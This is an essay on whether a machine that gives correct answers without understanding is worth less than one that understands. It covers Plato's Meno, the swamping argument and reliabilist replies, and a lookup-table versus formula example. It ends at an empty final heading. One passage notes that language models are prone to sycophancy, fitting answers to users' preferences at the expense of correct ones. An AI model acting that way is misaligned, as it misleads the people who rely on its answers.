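# Whether a machine that gets correct results without understanding them is worth less than one that understands

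## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

Suppose two machines give the same correct answers, but only one of them understands its subject. The question is whether the other machine is worth less. A similar question about people is an old problem in epistemology, the part of philosophy that deals with knowledge. It concerns whether someone who gets things right without seeing why they are right lacks anything of value. The problem now comes up about machines too. Computer programs suggest diagnoses, predict the shapes of proteins and pass professional exams, and researchers disagree about whether any of these programs understand what they are dealing with.

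### A table and a formula

*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers in psychology, philosophy and computer science, describes two imaginary programs that take a number of seconds and return the distance an object falls in that time. LOOK-UP has a finite table of observed distances, for one second, two seconds and so on, and returns the matching entry. EQUATION stores no observations and computes d = 0.5 × g × t², where t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared near the ground. For two seconds, it returns 19.6 metres. On the same test, LOOK-UP returns the correct distance for 83% of the inputs and EQUATION for 76%.

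The table outperforms the law of physics because the formula ignores air resistance. Real objects fall a little less far than it predicts, so where LOOK-UP has an entry, the observed distance can be more accurate than the calculated one. Chen and colleagues don't explain LOOK-UP's misses, but the obvious guess is that the table lacks entries for those times.

They then introduce two scientists who accept all of these facts but still disagree. Dr Benchmark thinks that understanding consists at least partly in scoring well on tests, and so concludes that LOOK-UP understands falling objects more deeply. Dr Decode thinks that a score is only indirect evidence of understanding, and favours EQUATION because the formula captures something about how the distances arise that the table holds at best implicitly.

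Their dispute is about which program understands more. Which program is worth more is a separate question, since someone could agree with Dr Decode about understanding and still buy LOOK-UP because it is right more often. A fair comparison needs equal scores. These are easy to arrange, because the two programs can behave identically if the test includes only times that appear in the table and falls where air has little effect.

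### The road to Larissa

In Plato's dialogue *Meno*, from around 385 BC, Socrates raises the same puzzle about people. He compares a guide who knows the road to the city of Larissa with one who has never been there but has a right opinion about which road it is. Both get their party to Larissa. Meno objects that the guide who knows will always find the way, while the guide with right opinion will sometimes miss it. Socrates replies that a man whose opinion is always right will always be right. Meno then wonders why anyone prizes knowledge more than right opinion.

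Socrates answers with the statues of Daedalus, a legendary sculptor whose figures could move. They run away unless they are tied down, so a tied statue is worth far more than an untied one. True opinions likewise escape from the soul until someone ties them down with "causal reasoning", in W.R.M. Lamb's 1924 translation. Haslanger's *Text Analysis Presentation*, for her philosophy students at MIT, uses a version that has "an account of the reason why", which is close to what many people now mean by understanding. *The Value of Knowledge*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a practical example. The road to Larissa may at first seem to lead the wrong way, and a guide with only a true opinion may then lose confidence.

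This gives limited help to someone who wants understanding to matter in machines. Even after the comparison with the statues, Socrates repeats that right opinion is no worse than knowledge as a guide to action. The tether adds permanence, which human opinions need because they drift. The entries in LOOK-UP's table don't drift, so Plato's reason for preferring knowledge doesn't apply to it, and any extra worth EQUATION has must come from something else. Language models are perhaps closer to the wavering guide, since they are prone to sycophancy, a tendency to fit answers to the user's stated preferences, which can replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

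### The same results on which questions?

"The same results" might mean the same answer to one question. If both programs return 19.6 metres for a two-second fall, for example, their answers are equally good, just as one arrival at Larissa is as good as another. The only remaining dispute is whether the way a right answer was produced can add to its value. Defenders of the swamping argument hold that a reliable source adds no value once the answer is true. Their opponents think success through ability is better than success through luck.

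More often, people mean that the two machines have given the same answers on every question tested so far. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, note that two people with the same track record can still differ in how they have organised what they know, and that this difference matters for new cases. A student who has learned by rote and a student who has grasped the principle can both get full marks. Engineers who build learning systems therefore keep back some test data, examples that the system never meets while it is learning. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, explains that success on test data suggests the system has picked up a real regularity and hasn't merely stored its training examples. This evidence isn't conclusive, because engineers often draw the test examples from the same source as the training examples, and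 the system may meet a different sort in use. A buyer therefore can't tell from equal records whether two machines will do equally well on new questions, which is largely an empirical matter.

In philosophers' thought experiments, the phrase can also mean that both machines give the same answers to every possible question. If someone extended LOOK-UP to a correct entry for every hundredth of a second up to ten seconds, a thousand entries in all, someone else corrected EQUATION for air, and no one ever asked about anything finer or longer, nobody could tell the two programs apart from outside. Anyone who still thought EQUATION was worth more would have to value something besides its answers.

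If "every possible question" covers only how far the object falls in a given time, a long enough table will contain every answer. The table needs more entries if the questions also include how far the object would fall on the Moon and why doubling the time quadruples the distance. A machine that answered all of these correctly would show every sign by which people ordinarily recognise understanding in one another, so it is doubtful whether the story still describes a machine that lacks understanding.

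Arguments on this topic go wrong when they switch from one of these meanings to another. An easy mistake is to start with two machines that give the same answer to every possible question, conclude that understanding makes no practical difference, and apply that conclusion to a product that has only done well on its tests so far.

### What is worth more, and to whom

"Worth less" is similarly ambiguous. It might apply to a single answer, to the machine as a source of answers, or to the position of the person who relies on the machine.

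A figure of 19.6 metres is equally useful from either program. But someone who buys a machine pays mostly for answers it hasn't given yet, so two machines that do equally well on today's question can differ greatly in value as sources of later answers. In the published example, LOOK-UP is the better source for anyone whose questions resemble the test.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes a doctor who asks an AI model about a perplexing case and gets an intriguing diagnosis. Suppose the model has scored 95% on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) for medical diagnosis. Another model could reach the same score by relying on superficial cues, so she can't judge from the score alone how far to trust this diagnosis. She could check how the model has done on similar cases, but which cases count as similar depends on the causes of the patient's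 disease, and those are what she is trying to find out. So she may have poor grounds for acting on the diagnosis even if it is correct and the model is excellent.

Relying on someone else's answer isn't necessarily bad. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey imagines a traveller who arrives at the station in Chicago and asks the first adult she sees for directions to the Sears Tower. The passer-by knows the area and tells her. Most people would say that the traveller now knows the way, even though her success owes more to the passer-by's abilities than to her own. The traveller would still have reached the tower if the passer-by had only been reciting memorised directions.

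If she wanted to learn something, however, the source's understanding could matter more to her. Queloz and Beckmann compare Tycho Brahe, who recorded the positions of the planets for two decades, with Johannes Kepler, who distilled the records into three laws. Brahe's heir gets a thick book of coordinates, while Kepler's can work out the positions from the laws and a few measurements for each planet. EQUATION could teach its user in the same way if she sees the formula, but if the screen shows only "19.6", she learns no more than LOOK-UP's user.

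Even an explanation may not give a user understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) contrasts Myles Burnyeat, who held that understanding doesn't pass from speaker to hearer as knowledge does, with Stephen Grimm, who thinks it sometimes passes quite easily. If a friend explains why she is late with the one word "traffic", you understand because you already know about roads and rush hours. A user who doesn't know the physics may get little from d = 0.5 × g × t², so a machine's understanding and its user's understanding are separate goods, and getting one doesn't guarantee the other.

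### Value as a means and value for its own sake

Philosophers also distinguish two kinds of value. A thing has instrumental value if it is worth having because of what it leads to, and final value if it is worth having for its own sake. Correct answers about falling objects mostly have instrumental value, for instance to someone designing a parachute. Philosophers disagree about whether understanding is valuable because it leads to more correct answers later, for its own sake, or both.

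Two things alike in every detail may still differ in final value, the value a thing has for its own sake. The usual example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, is a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. People value it for its own sake, and more than an exact replica, purely because it was hers. Some philosophers dispute this account of final value. If it is right, a thing's origin can contribute to its worth, and equal worth doesn't follow from identical outputs without a further premise. The claim that understanding confers value in this way would need a separate argument.

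The instrumental case for EQUATION as a source of answers depends on the chance that it will do better on some future question. If the two programs match on every possible question, that case fails. The user's position can still differ, because she may have no way of knowing that they match. The claim that understanding has final value is unaffected by the match.

### What counts as understanding

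Most philosophers start from the idea that understanding a thing means grasping how its parts depend on one another. James Woodward ties this grasp to the ability to answer questions of the form "what if things had been different?" A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one she has never seen, and can predict how changing one part will affect the others. Theories of understanding differ beyond this shared idea, and Chen and colleagues sort them into two families, to which a theorist may add either of two requirements.

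On a model-based account, understanding depends on what a system has inside it. EQUATION explicitly represents how distance depends on time and LOOK-UP does not, so EQUATION counts as understanding better even when the two score the same. With the Moon's g of roughly 1.6 instead of Earth's 9.8, the same formula gives 3.2 metres for a two-second fall, which a table of falls on Earth cannot provide. This is Dr Decode's position. Its weakness is that theorists have to specify which internal features matter and find a reliable way to detect them. The system also has to be able to use those features. Chen and colleagues imagine a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who often misapplies it, and they expect most of us to hesitate to say that she understands the law.

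On an ability-based account, understanding consists in what the system can do. Dr Benchmark holds a blunt version of this view. A more careful version counts performance on new cases, so LOOK-UP fails when asked about a time that isn't in its table. But if someone added the missing times, the ability theorist would have to either credit the enlarged table with understanding or require other kinds of ability. Alison Hills, for example, requires what she calls cognitive control, which a list of distances doesn't provide. It includes being able to draw inferences from the relation between a fact and the reason for it.

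The two families are easy to combine. For Freeborn, understanding requires an internal model that tracks real regularities in its target and supports reliable prediction. Understanding comes in degrees on his view, and a system that has only memorised its data, such as LOOK-UP, has none.

One added requirement is that the system's contents or abilities must have come from the thing it is supposed to understand. Chen and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that sorts a picture into "class 949". The class is connected with strawberries because the training pictures were of strawberries. LOOK-UP does rather well on this requirement. If its entries are real measurements, they link it to actual falling objects, air resistance included, and it might qualify as understanding something narrow, though hardly gravity. Chen and colleagues don't specify EQUATION's history.

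The other added requirement is conscious experience. It doesn't readily distinguish the two programs, presumably because nobody imagines that either feels anything. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) keeps this issue separate by distinguishing functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied and experiential understanding that humans have. A person who accepts only the experiential kind will probably deny that EQUATION understands anything, and for her no existing machine can be the one that understands in the comparison.

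Which account matters may depend on what the machine is for. Chen and colleagues suggest that performance may be what matters in a tool. Researchers who study a chess program to learn its strategies have more reason to care about how it works internally. For an artificial therapist or companion, history and experience plausibly matter more.

A programmer can tell LOOK-UP from EQUATION by opening the file, but no such quick check exists for a language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots. In training, software feeds the model text and adjusts its many internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the word, or piece of a word, that comes next. To produce text, the model turns the words so far into probabilities for the next piece, the software picks a piece and adds it, and the cycle repeats. Nobody writes in a table or a formula, so researchers have to find out whether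 a given correct answer came from something like LOOK-UP, something like EQUATION, or a mixture of the two.

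## The view that only the correct answer counts

Many people would say that the two machines are worth the same, because people have them only for their answers. Queloz and Beckmann call this attitude indifferentism. Indifferentists take no side on whether machines understand anything, and think the question doesn't matter as long as the outputs are the ones people want. Queloz and Beckmann reject the view and say it is "more often practised than defended in print". They cite only two sources for it: an article in which the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues against the demand that AI systems be interpretable, and a podcast interview with the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini.

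A guest on Robert Wiblin's podcast attributes the habit of judging AI systems only by their output to how researchers build them. Researchers take a simple, flexible algorithm, give it enormous amounts of data and computing power, and get wonderful results. After doing this enough times, they tend to stop thinking about what happens between input and output.

### Defenders and near relations

Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, comes closest to defending the view outright. Carlini and Scarfe's *Nicholas Carlini (Google DeepMind)* (2025) is an episode of the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, mostly about security. Asked there whether language models reason, he says that it depends entirely on the definition, and that sceptics and enthusiasts each choose one that gives the answer they already favour. He would rather check whether the model did what its user wanted. If it is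 right "in all of the cases", he doesn't know that he would care much whether it reasoned or used a lookup table.

That remark is hesitant and depends on a doubtful condition, which Scarfe, the host, immediately challenges. He and Carlini had been discussing a language model from 2023 that plays good chess. Scarfe suggests that it would break if someone changed the notation. Carlini agrees and says he has tried it. When he asked a model to use the notation of old chess books, it wrote something that looked like a list of moves but had nothing to do with the board. Carlini says he would have to think hard to write moves that way himself, but he would get them right because he understands the board.

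Carlini still doesn't conclude that the process matters. He says nobody would mock an image classifier for failing on a different collection of pictures from the one it was trained on, and that a developer who wants good results on some kind of case should train the model on that kind of case. This position is fairly robust, since failures on new cases show that the training was too narrow, and the remedy is to widen it. Carlini does show some interest in the model's internals, though, and takes its long runs of legal moves as a sign that something in it accurately represents the board.

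Miessler (2025) argues in *Judge AI by Outputs, not Mechanism* that a machine understands if it produces an output that would have required understanding from a human. He sounds more firmly indifferent to understanding when he wants people to stop wasting effort on whether AI understands, and when he says that music is real if it makes you dance and feel things. But his rule treats outputs as the evidence of understanding, so it doesn't tell us what a machine would be worth if it produced the same outputs without understanding. Under his rule, no such machine could exist.

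Alan Turing's position in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) is easy to mistake for the view that only the correct answer counts. Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too meaningless to discuss, and proposed asking instead whether a machine could do well at a game. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine in another room and tries to work out which is which. Typing hides looks and voices, so the interrogator can judge only by the answers.

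The Turing test measures only conduct, but Turing did not treat parroting and understanding as equally good. He compared his game to an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a student really understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his example, an examiner asks a poet whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line of the poet's sonnet. The poet answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner tries "a winter's day", which would scan, and the poet replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing claimed that a machine that kept answering this well would deserve the same credit as a person. This is a claim about evidence, so someone could accept it and still think that a machine found to be only parroting is worth less.

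### Two cups of espresso

The argument indifferentists need comes from philosophers who made it for another purpose. In *The Search for the Source of Epistemic Good*, Zagzebski (2003) asks what makes knowledge better than true belief. She is criticizing reliabilism, the theory that knowledge is, roughly, true belief produced by a reliable process. She compares such a process to an espresso machine, whose reliability is good only because espresso is good. A tap that drips reliably isn't good, because nobody wants the drips. And if an espresso tastes good, it is no better for having come from a reliable machine.

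Pritchard (2016), in *Veritism and Epistemic Value*, asks the reader to picture two cups of coffee that are identical in smell, texture and colour, and clearly delicious. One came from a reliable machine and the other from an unreliable machine that happened to get it right this time. Would you pay more for the first? Most people wouldn't, and Pritchard sets out the reasoning behind this as an argument about belief:

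1. If a property of a thing is valuable only as a means to some further good, and the thing already has that good, then the property adds no value to it.
2. Being reliably produced is valuable in a belief only as a means to the belief's being true.
3. So a reliably produced true belief is worth no more than any other true belief.
4. Knowledge is reliably produced true belief.
5. So knowledge is worth no more than true belief.

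This is called the swamping argument, after the idea that the value of a true answer swamps any value its source might have added.

The first premise is a general principle about means and ends. The second is about belief and needs support, because origin seems to add value to some other things, such as Princess Diana's dress or a book printed on a Gutenberg press (the second example is from *The Value of Knowledge*, a 2011 handout for a Harvard course). A defender of the argument can say that beliefs are different by appealing to veritism, the view that, from the standpoint of inquiry, only true belief has final value and only false belief has final disvalue. Anything else that epistemologists praise in a belief is then only a means to truth.

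Pritchard points out that, given veritism, the argument doesn't depend on reliabilism. It applies to any property that matters only because it helps people reach the truth, so one could substitute understanding for reliability. If understanding in the source is valuable only because it leads to correct answers, then a correct answer is no better for having come from a source that understood, and EQUATION's answer of 19.6 metres is worth exactly as much as LOOK-UP's.

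Zagzebski doesn't think that only the output matters. She believes knowledge is worth more than true belief, so she takes the argument's conclusion as a sign that reliabilists are mistaken. Jonathan Kvanvig raises the same problem for reliabilism and ends up giving special value to understanding. An indifferentist who borrows the argument has to keep its premises and accept the conclusion that Zagzebski and Kvanvig found unacceptable.

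Pritchard finds the conclusion less troubling because he thinks philosophers usually overstate it. The second premise concerns value from the standpoint of inquiry, so the argument can only show that knowledge has no more of that kind of value than true belief has. Knowledge could still be worth more for practical reasons, or because of its place in a good life. In *Truth as a Fundamental Value* (2024), he denies that treating truth as a fundamental value commits anyone to preferring truth to knowledge or understanding, so a veritist need not be an indifferentist.

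Zagzebski's solution may help the indifferentist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she traces the problem to picturing a belief as the product of a machine, separate from whatever made it. She instead treats knowing as a state of the person that includes how she came to believe, and thinks the source adds value to that state roughly as a good motive adds value to an act. The Harvard handout notes that philosophers also dispute whether motives add value to acts. But even if she is right about people, a number on a screen is the product of a machine and is separate from the program that computed it. Anyone using her reply to defend EQUATION would have to show that the program is enough like a person for its answers to count as its own acts. Nobody would think this of a formula with three symbols, and it is controversial even for the largest language models.

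### The twin of the first premise

J. Adam Carter and Benjamin Jarvis (2012) attack the argument's first premise, that a property valuable only as a means to some further good adds no value to a thing that already has that good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think that anyone who accepts this premise should also accept that such a property adds no value to a thing that lacks the good.

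If justification, the property of being backed by good reasons, matters only as a means to truth, then the first premise implies that it adds nothing to a true belief, and its counterpart implies that it adds nothing to a false one. Every belief is either true or false, so justification never makes any belief better. Carter and Jarvis find this hard to accept and conclude that the first premise is suspect.

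The parallel claim about bad products is hard to deny for coffee, since a bitter cup is no better for having come from a machine that usually makes good ones. According to the Harvard handout, Zagzebski would presumably agree, which makes "swamping" a poor name for her version of the argument. If a reliable source adds no value even to a bad product, it has no value for a good product to swamp.

Julien Dutant (2013) defends the first premise. He replies that the unwelcome consequences follow only if one grants some controversial assumptions, and that they aren't absurd anyway. An example makes the second point easier to accept. Suppose two doctors reach the same wrong diagnosis, one by carefully reading test results from samples the laboratory mixed up, and the other by guessing. Most people would rate the first doctor more highly. But her patient gets the same wrong treatment, and people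 seem to admire the doctor and the way she works, which will serve her next patient well, rather than the belief itself. If so, it isn't absurd to say that her good reasons make this particular belief no better. The example doesn't refute someone who thinks that a well-supported false belief is itself better than a wild guess.

Bjelde (2020), in *All swamping, no problem*, concludes instead that the swamping problem favours evidence monism over truth monism. Evidence monism holds that evidence, rather than truth, is the one fundamental good of inquiry. On that view, having good evidence is valuable for its own sake, so neither the first premise nor its twin can remove its value. This saves the principle but doesn't help an indifferentist, because two true answers can then differ in value if only one is supported by evidence. The indifferentist needs something like Dutant's reply, along with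 the claim that when we admire careful reasoning, we are admiring the reasoner rather than the answer.

### From the cup to the machine

The swamping argument concerns a cup of coffee that is already good, so it establishes little about machines. Nobody in the debate denies that a reliable coffee machine is worth more than an unreliable one, since only the reliable one will keep making good coffee. Alvin Goldman and Erik Olsson defend reliabilism by appealing to those future good cups. Pritchard objects that this value belongs to the machine and not to the cup already made. He thereby protects the swamping argument, but only by conceding that the machines differ in value. Someone buying a machine rather than a single answer therefore can't use the argument to show that it doesn't matter which machine she gets.

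The example also makes the comparison easy by assuming you already know that both cups are delicious. If the cups were covered, it would be sensible to choose the one from the reliable machine, even though its reliability wouldn't improve the coffee. People who consult AI models are often in a similar position because they can't tell whether an answer is correct.

Carlini once spent two or three hours on a hard programming problem. When OpenAI released its language model o1 in late 2024, he gave it the same problem, and in about two minutes it produced a program that ran ten times faster than his. He could test it against his own solution, and it was correct. It would have been odd for him to value that program less because he didn't know how o1 had arrived at it. On another occasion, a model wrote him some database code that would have let an attacker insert their own commands. He noticed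 because he knows how to read such code, and he worries about people who don't. Ignoring how a model produced its output is reasonable for someone who can judge that output, but risky for anyone else.

The indifferentist can adjust her view to say that a machine's worth depends only on its reliability, the rate at which it gives correct outputs over the cases that matter to its owner. On this view, correct answers are still all that count, without any reference to understanding, but two machines with the same record so far need not be worth the same. To reach a conclusion about the machines themselves, she needs the stronger claim that two machines are worth the same if they would give the same outputs on every possible input.

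### The same outputs on every possible input

This claim has considerable merit. Suppose someone replaces EQUATION overnight with a table that gives the same figure EQUATION would for any time a user could enter. The parachute designers who use it would work from the same figures as before, so every parachute would open or fail to open as it would have done anyway. Even if the replacement is worth less, no one who relies on its answers will ever be worse off. Asking the designers to pay extra for the original seems like asking them to pay extra for one of two identical cups.

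This view also avoids an argument about the definition of "understanding". Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode could disagree forever about whether a machine understands, even though both see the same results. Carlini's complaint about the word "reasoning" applies here too.

A believer in the value of understanding will reply that more than the designers' interests is at stake, since understanding may have final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake. The indifferentist can borrow Pritchard's remark that valuing a reliable process for its own sake, when its whole point is to lead to truth, is a kind of fetishism, like a miser's love of money. Pritchard doesn't extend this to understanding, which he thinks may well have final value, like wisdom, because of its part in a flourishing life. But that is a reason for people to want understanding. It would apply to a machine only if the machine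 had a life that could go well or badly, or if its understanding somehow became part of ours. The indifferentist hasn't refuted the reply, but she can fairly ask how the value of understanding in a human life carries over to a machine.

Her claim accounts less well for practical differences that don't show up in the outputs, such as size. If the table of 1,000 falling times also had to cover 3,000 different strengths of gravity, it would need three million entries, and 1,000 different densities of air would bring it to three billion. The formula already has a symbol for gravity and needs only a correction for the air. Ned Block's imaginary machine, which holds a conversation by looking up a stored reply to everything anyone might say, could never be built. A language with 50,000 word-pieces has about 10<sup>94</sup> possible messages of twenty pieces each, while the observable universe contains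 something like 10<sup>80</sup> atoms.

An indifferentist can reply that bulk and cost are ordinary drawbacks and have nothing to do with understanding. That's fair, but her claim then has few clear applications. For narrow tasks such as predicting how objects fall, we can build a table that matches a formula everywhere. For open-ended tasks such as conversation, a machine that matched a competent speaker on every input would have to work out its replies somehow, so it would be even harder to say it lacks understanding.

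Machines that give the same output for every input can also differ in how changes affect them. Adapting EQUATION to the Moon takes one new number, while LOOK-UP needs a new set of measurements. But an error can do more damage in the formula, since a wrong digit in g spoils every answer and a wrong digit in the table spoils only one. Still, most software is repeatedly corrected and adapted, and a buyer who expects to do this has a reason to care about what is inside, even if the two programs behave identically when she buys them.

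The last difficulty is finding out whether two machines match. Queloz and Beckmann argue that only something that persists from case to case can justify trust in a new case, so even a doctor who claims to care only about results has to form a view about the process behind them. This is an exaggeration for a small table, since an inspector could check all 1,000 entries without asking where they came from. When there are too many inputs to check, she needs some other reason to believe that the outputs will be right, and a formula she can read gives her one. But the formula helps because she can follow how the program works. This is different from the program understanding its subject, since a machine might understand something by a method that no inspector could follow.

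## The view that understanding matters because it makes later answers correct

Someone can agree with the indifferentist that a correct answer is no better when its source understands it, and still prefer a machine that understands because she expects it to give more correct answers later. On this view, understanding has instrumental value. *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024), for example, predicts that machine understanding will probably make AI more efficient, effective and general. Philosophers first developed this argument about knowledge, starting from Plato's idea that knowledge is true opinion that has been tied down.

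### The tether as stability

Olsson (2007), in *Reliabilism, Stability, and the Value of Knowledge*, updates the road to Larissa. A driver relies on a navigation system that is unreliable but happens to be right at the first junction. Further on, it sends her down a road that ends in the middle of nowhere. She concludes that the system is faulty and begins to doubt its earlier advice too, including the correct advice. This would have been less likely to happen with a reliable system, so a true belief from a reliable source tends to last longer. If P(A | B) is the probability of A given B, Olsson's claim is:

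P(the belief stays put | it is true and came from a reliable process) > P(the belief stays put | it is true and came from an unreliable process)

Zagzebski's comparison with coffee doesn't hold here, because a wrong second direction can make the driver abandon a correct first one, while a bad second cup doesn't spoil the first.

Olsson adds that a traveller who keeps her true belief about where Larissa is has a better chance of getting there than one who loses it on the way. He concludes that a reliable source improves her chance of arriving. This kind of inference can fail. Being an academic philosopher makes you more likely to have a doctorate, and having a doctorate makes you more likely to be well paid, but being an academic philosopher doesn't make you more likely to be well paid. Olsson thinks his own inference holds because reliability helps the traveller only by making her belief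 last. A reliable system will also help the driver at the next junction, so this isn't quite true of her, but the extra help only strengthens his conclusion.

The driver must also remember which of her beliefs came from the system, be willing to give them up, and have other sources, such as her eyes, that are good enough to catch its mistakes. Olsson admits that the first condition is doubtful, because in psychological experiments people rarely remember the reasons for their beliefs and often keep a belief after learning that the evidence for it was worthless. He replies that people do keep track of their reasons when a belief matters to them and they expect to have to defend it, as scientists do.

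Jonathan Kvanvig objects that dogmatic beliefs are also stable, however people acquired them. Olsson answers that his claim is only that knowledge is more likely to be stable than true belief without knowledge. Similarly, birds are more likely to fly than things that aren't birds, even though aeroplanes fly too.

Plato's tether therefore applies to machines to some extent. The entries in LOOK-UP's table don't change, but a user who catches the program giving one wrong distance may stop trusting the right ones. But this is a reason to prefer whichever program makes fewer mistakes, which on the published test is LOOK-UP.

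### The next junction

Goldman and Olsson (2009), in *Reliabilism and the Value of Knowledge*, ask what happens at the second junction. Imagine two drivers whose systems both give correct advice at the first one. One system is reliable and the other was lucky. The drivers now have the same true belief about the first turn, but the driver with the reliable system is more likely to get the second turn right. Olsson and Jönsson (2011), in *Kinds of Learning and the Likelihood of Future True Beliefs*, write the general claim as an inequality, in which S is a person and p is something S believes:

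P(S acquires further true beliefs of a similar kind | S knows that p) > P(S acquires further true beliefs of a similar kind | S has a mere true belief that p)

"Knows" here means that S has a true belief from a reliable process, and a mere true belief is a true belief from an unreliable one. Goldman and Olsson name four empirical assumptions that the inequality needs:

- **Non-uniqueness:** someone who meets a problem of a certain type is likely to meet the same type again.
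- **Cross-temporal access:** a method that she used once is usually available the next time.
- **Learning:** if she used a method and nothing seemed to go wrong, she is likely to use it again.
- **Generality:** a method that is reliable in one situation is likely to be reliable in similar ones.

Each assumption has exceptions. For example, some problems come up only once in a lifetime, and thieves sometimes steal navigation systems. Goldman and Olsson therefore claim only that knowledge is normally worth more than mere true belief, just as birds normally fly. Olsson, Tjøstheim and colleagues (2023) later argued in *The Cognitive Basis of the Conditional Probability Solution to the Value Problem* that the four assumptions roughly describe what it means for a creature to be adapted to its environment, so it would be surprising if they usually failed.

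The argument avoids the swamping problem because the extra value comes from other beliefs. Goldman and Olsson compare having a thousand dollars with having a thousand dollars and a lottery ticket that has a 10% chance of winning another thousand. The second is better, even though the ticket is valuable only because of the money it might win and you already have some. By contrast, a bank certificate for a lump of gold that you own adds nothing to the value of the gold. Like the certificate, a reliable source adds nothing to a true belief considered alone, but it also makes the next belief more likely to be true, as the ticket gives you a chance of more money.

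### A sign of value or a source of it

Markus Werning objected that the inequality doesn't make knowledge a means to anything. The driver's correct belief at the first junction doesn't cause the system to be right at the second. Her knowledge of the first turn is only a sign that more true beliefs will follow, and it seems to add nothing to what she has now. Jäger's *Reliability and Future True Belief* (2011) also mentions a paper he wrote with Wayne Davis that questions whether the argument is valid.

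Olsson (2009), in *In Defense of the Conditional Probability Solution to the Swamping Problem*, agrees with Werning that knowledge isn't a means to future true beliefs, but denies that only means and ends have value. A medical test result that indicates good health is good to have, although it doesn't make anyone healthy. Olsson calls this indicator value, and says that knowledge has it because it indicates future true beliefs.

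The reply explains why people are glad to learn that a source is reliable. But a good test result does not make a patient healthier, and a sign stops mattering once you know what it indicates. Brown (2012), in *The Utility of Knowledge*, gives the example of a shopper who picks yellow bananas because colour is her best guide to whether they are ripe inside. Once she has peeled them, she no longer needs to go by the colour. Dutant (2012), in *The Value and Expected Value of Knowledge*, goes further and thinks that anyone who ranks knowledge above true belief has confused expected value with value itself.

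Another objection, from a workshop audience, is that a false belief from a reliable source is nearly as good a sign of future true beliefs as a true one, because the source is equally reliable in both cases. Olsson replies that a visible mistake may discourage the user from relying on the source, and that a true belief also has value in itself. The reply is a fair defence of the inequality, but it supports Pritchard's point about coffee machines, that the future value belongs to the source.

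A machine produces its later answers and isn't merely a sign of them. Someone choosing a machine can therefore accept everything Werning says about the driver's belief and still prefer the reliable system as a means, in the ordinary sense, to later true beliefs.

### When every answer is already right

Brown turned the argument into a calculation. He measures the value of learning some fact X by how much it raises the number of true beliefs you should expect a person to have. If V<sub>i</sub> stands for "her belief number i is true", the value of X is the sum, over all her beliefs, of

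P(V<sub>i</sub> | X) − P(V<sub>i</sub>)

If a person has only one belief and you learn that it is true, learning that it also came from a reliable process adds nothing, because the expected number of true beliefs is already one. This is the swamping problem again. If she has two beliefs, learning that the true one came from a reliable process usually raises the expected number. For example, if two students both get the first exam question right, one by a sound method and the other, for all you know, by a lucky guess, you should expect the student with the sound method to do better on the second question.

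But if you learn that all of a person's beliefs are true, reliability again adds nothing. Brown imagines Dee and Dum, both now dead, who held the same beliefs all their lives, all of them true. Dee's came from an impeccable process and Dum's from something like an astrologer. By Brown's measure they did equally well, though he expects many readers to feel that Dee had the better life. He concludes that the argument from later true beliefs only partly succeeds. The argument is limited in the same way when a table matches EQUATION on every question.

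Goldman, who favours a different solution from Olsson's, offers an explanation for the preference for Dee. People first value good motives because they usually lead to good acts, and then come to value them for their own sake, even when no good act follows. People may have come to value reliable ways of forming beliefs in the same way. Goldman and Olsson present this as a psychological hypothesis and admit that it lacks rigorous empirical support. If it is right, the preference for Dee is a habit that grew out of ordinary cases, where a reliable process leads to more true beliefs.

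### Two navigation systems

Jäger has a counterexample to the inequality. A driver on the way to Larissa uses a fairly reliable navigation system, which is right at the first two crossroads and wrong at the next three. In another version, she thinks the system is broken and guesses correctly at the first two crossroads, then buys an excellent system that is right at the other three. She knew the way at the start only in the first version, but she ends up with more true beliefs in the second.

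Olsson and Jönsson reply that the driver breaks the learning assumption by switching from guessing to the new system when nothing has gone wrong. Jäger finds this odd, since any sensible person knows that guessing is unreliable and will stop as soon as she can. Olsson and Jönsson then concede more than they need to by building a similar case that satisfies all four assumptions. In it, a driver with little money has a faulty system. She can replace it with a mediocre one, or keep it until it breaks down completely, when her insurer will give her an excellent one. If she buys the mediocre system, she gains knowledge now but will probably have fewer true beliefs in the long run.

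They still think the inequality holds, because it concerns proportions across many cases and these cases are rare. Jäger asks for statistics, but nobody in the exchange has any. A buyer doesn't have to settle this. If she knows what she would use instead, she should compare the machine with that. Even a machine that works tolerably well can be a bad purchase if it stops her from getting a better one.

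Jäger also argues that people keep using a reliable method mostly because they believe it is reliable. Olsson and Jönsson think inertia is enough to explain this, since many creatures repeat what hasn't failed. Jäger's account seems closer to the truth for expensive machines. A hospital that doesn't know one diagnostic program is better than another may well replace the better one to save money, and lose the correct answers that program would have given.

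### From reliability to understanding

Goldman and Olsson don't mention understanding in their argument, and a long, accurate table is a reliable source by their definition. Extending the argument to understanding therefore requires showing that a machine that understands will be right more often, on the questions its owner will actually ask, than a machine with the same record but without understanding.

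Understanding doesn't automatically make later answers correct. On Chen and colleagues' test, the formula is right less often than the table. A machine could also contain a good model of its subject and fail to use it.

The assumption of generality is the most promising place for the extension. A method that is reliable in one situation is likely to be reliable in similar ones, but which situations count as similar depends on the method. If LOOK-UP's table has entries only for falls of 2.3 and 2.4 seconds, a fall of 2.35 seconds is a new problem for it, while for EQUATION it is the same problem with a different number. If understanding means grasping how the parts of a subject depend on one another, a machine that uses its understanding should be able to handle any case in which those dependences still hold, even if it has not encountered a similar one.

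Even if this is right, the swamping argument applies to understanding as it did to reliability. For people who value understanding only because it makes later answers correct, a machine's understanding is worth exactly as much as the extra correct answers it brings.

### How far a record can replace insight

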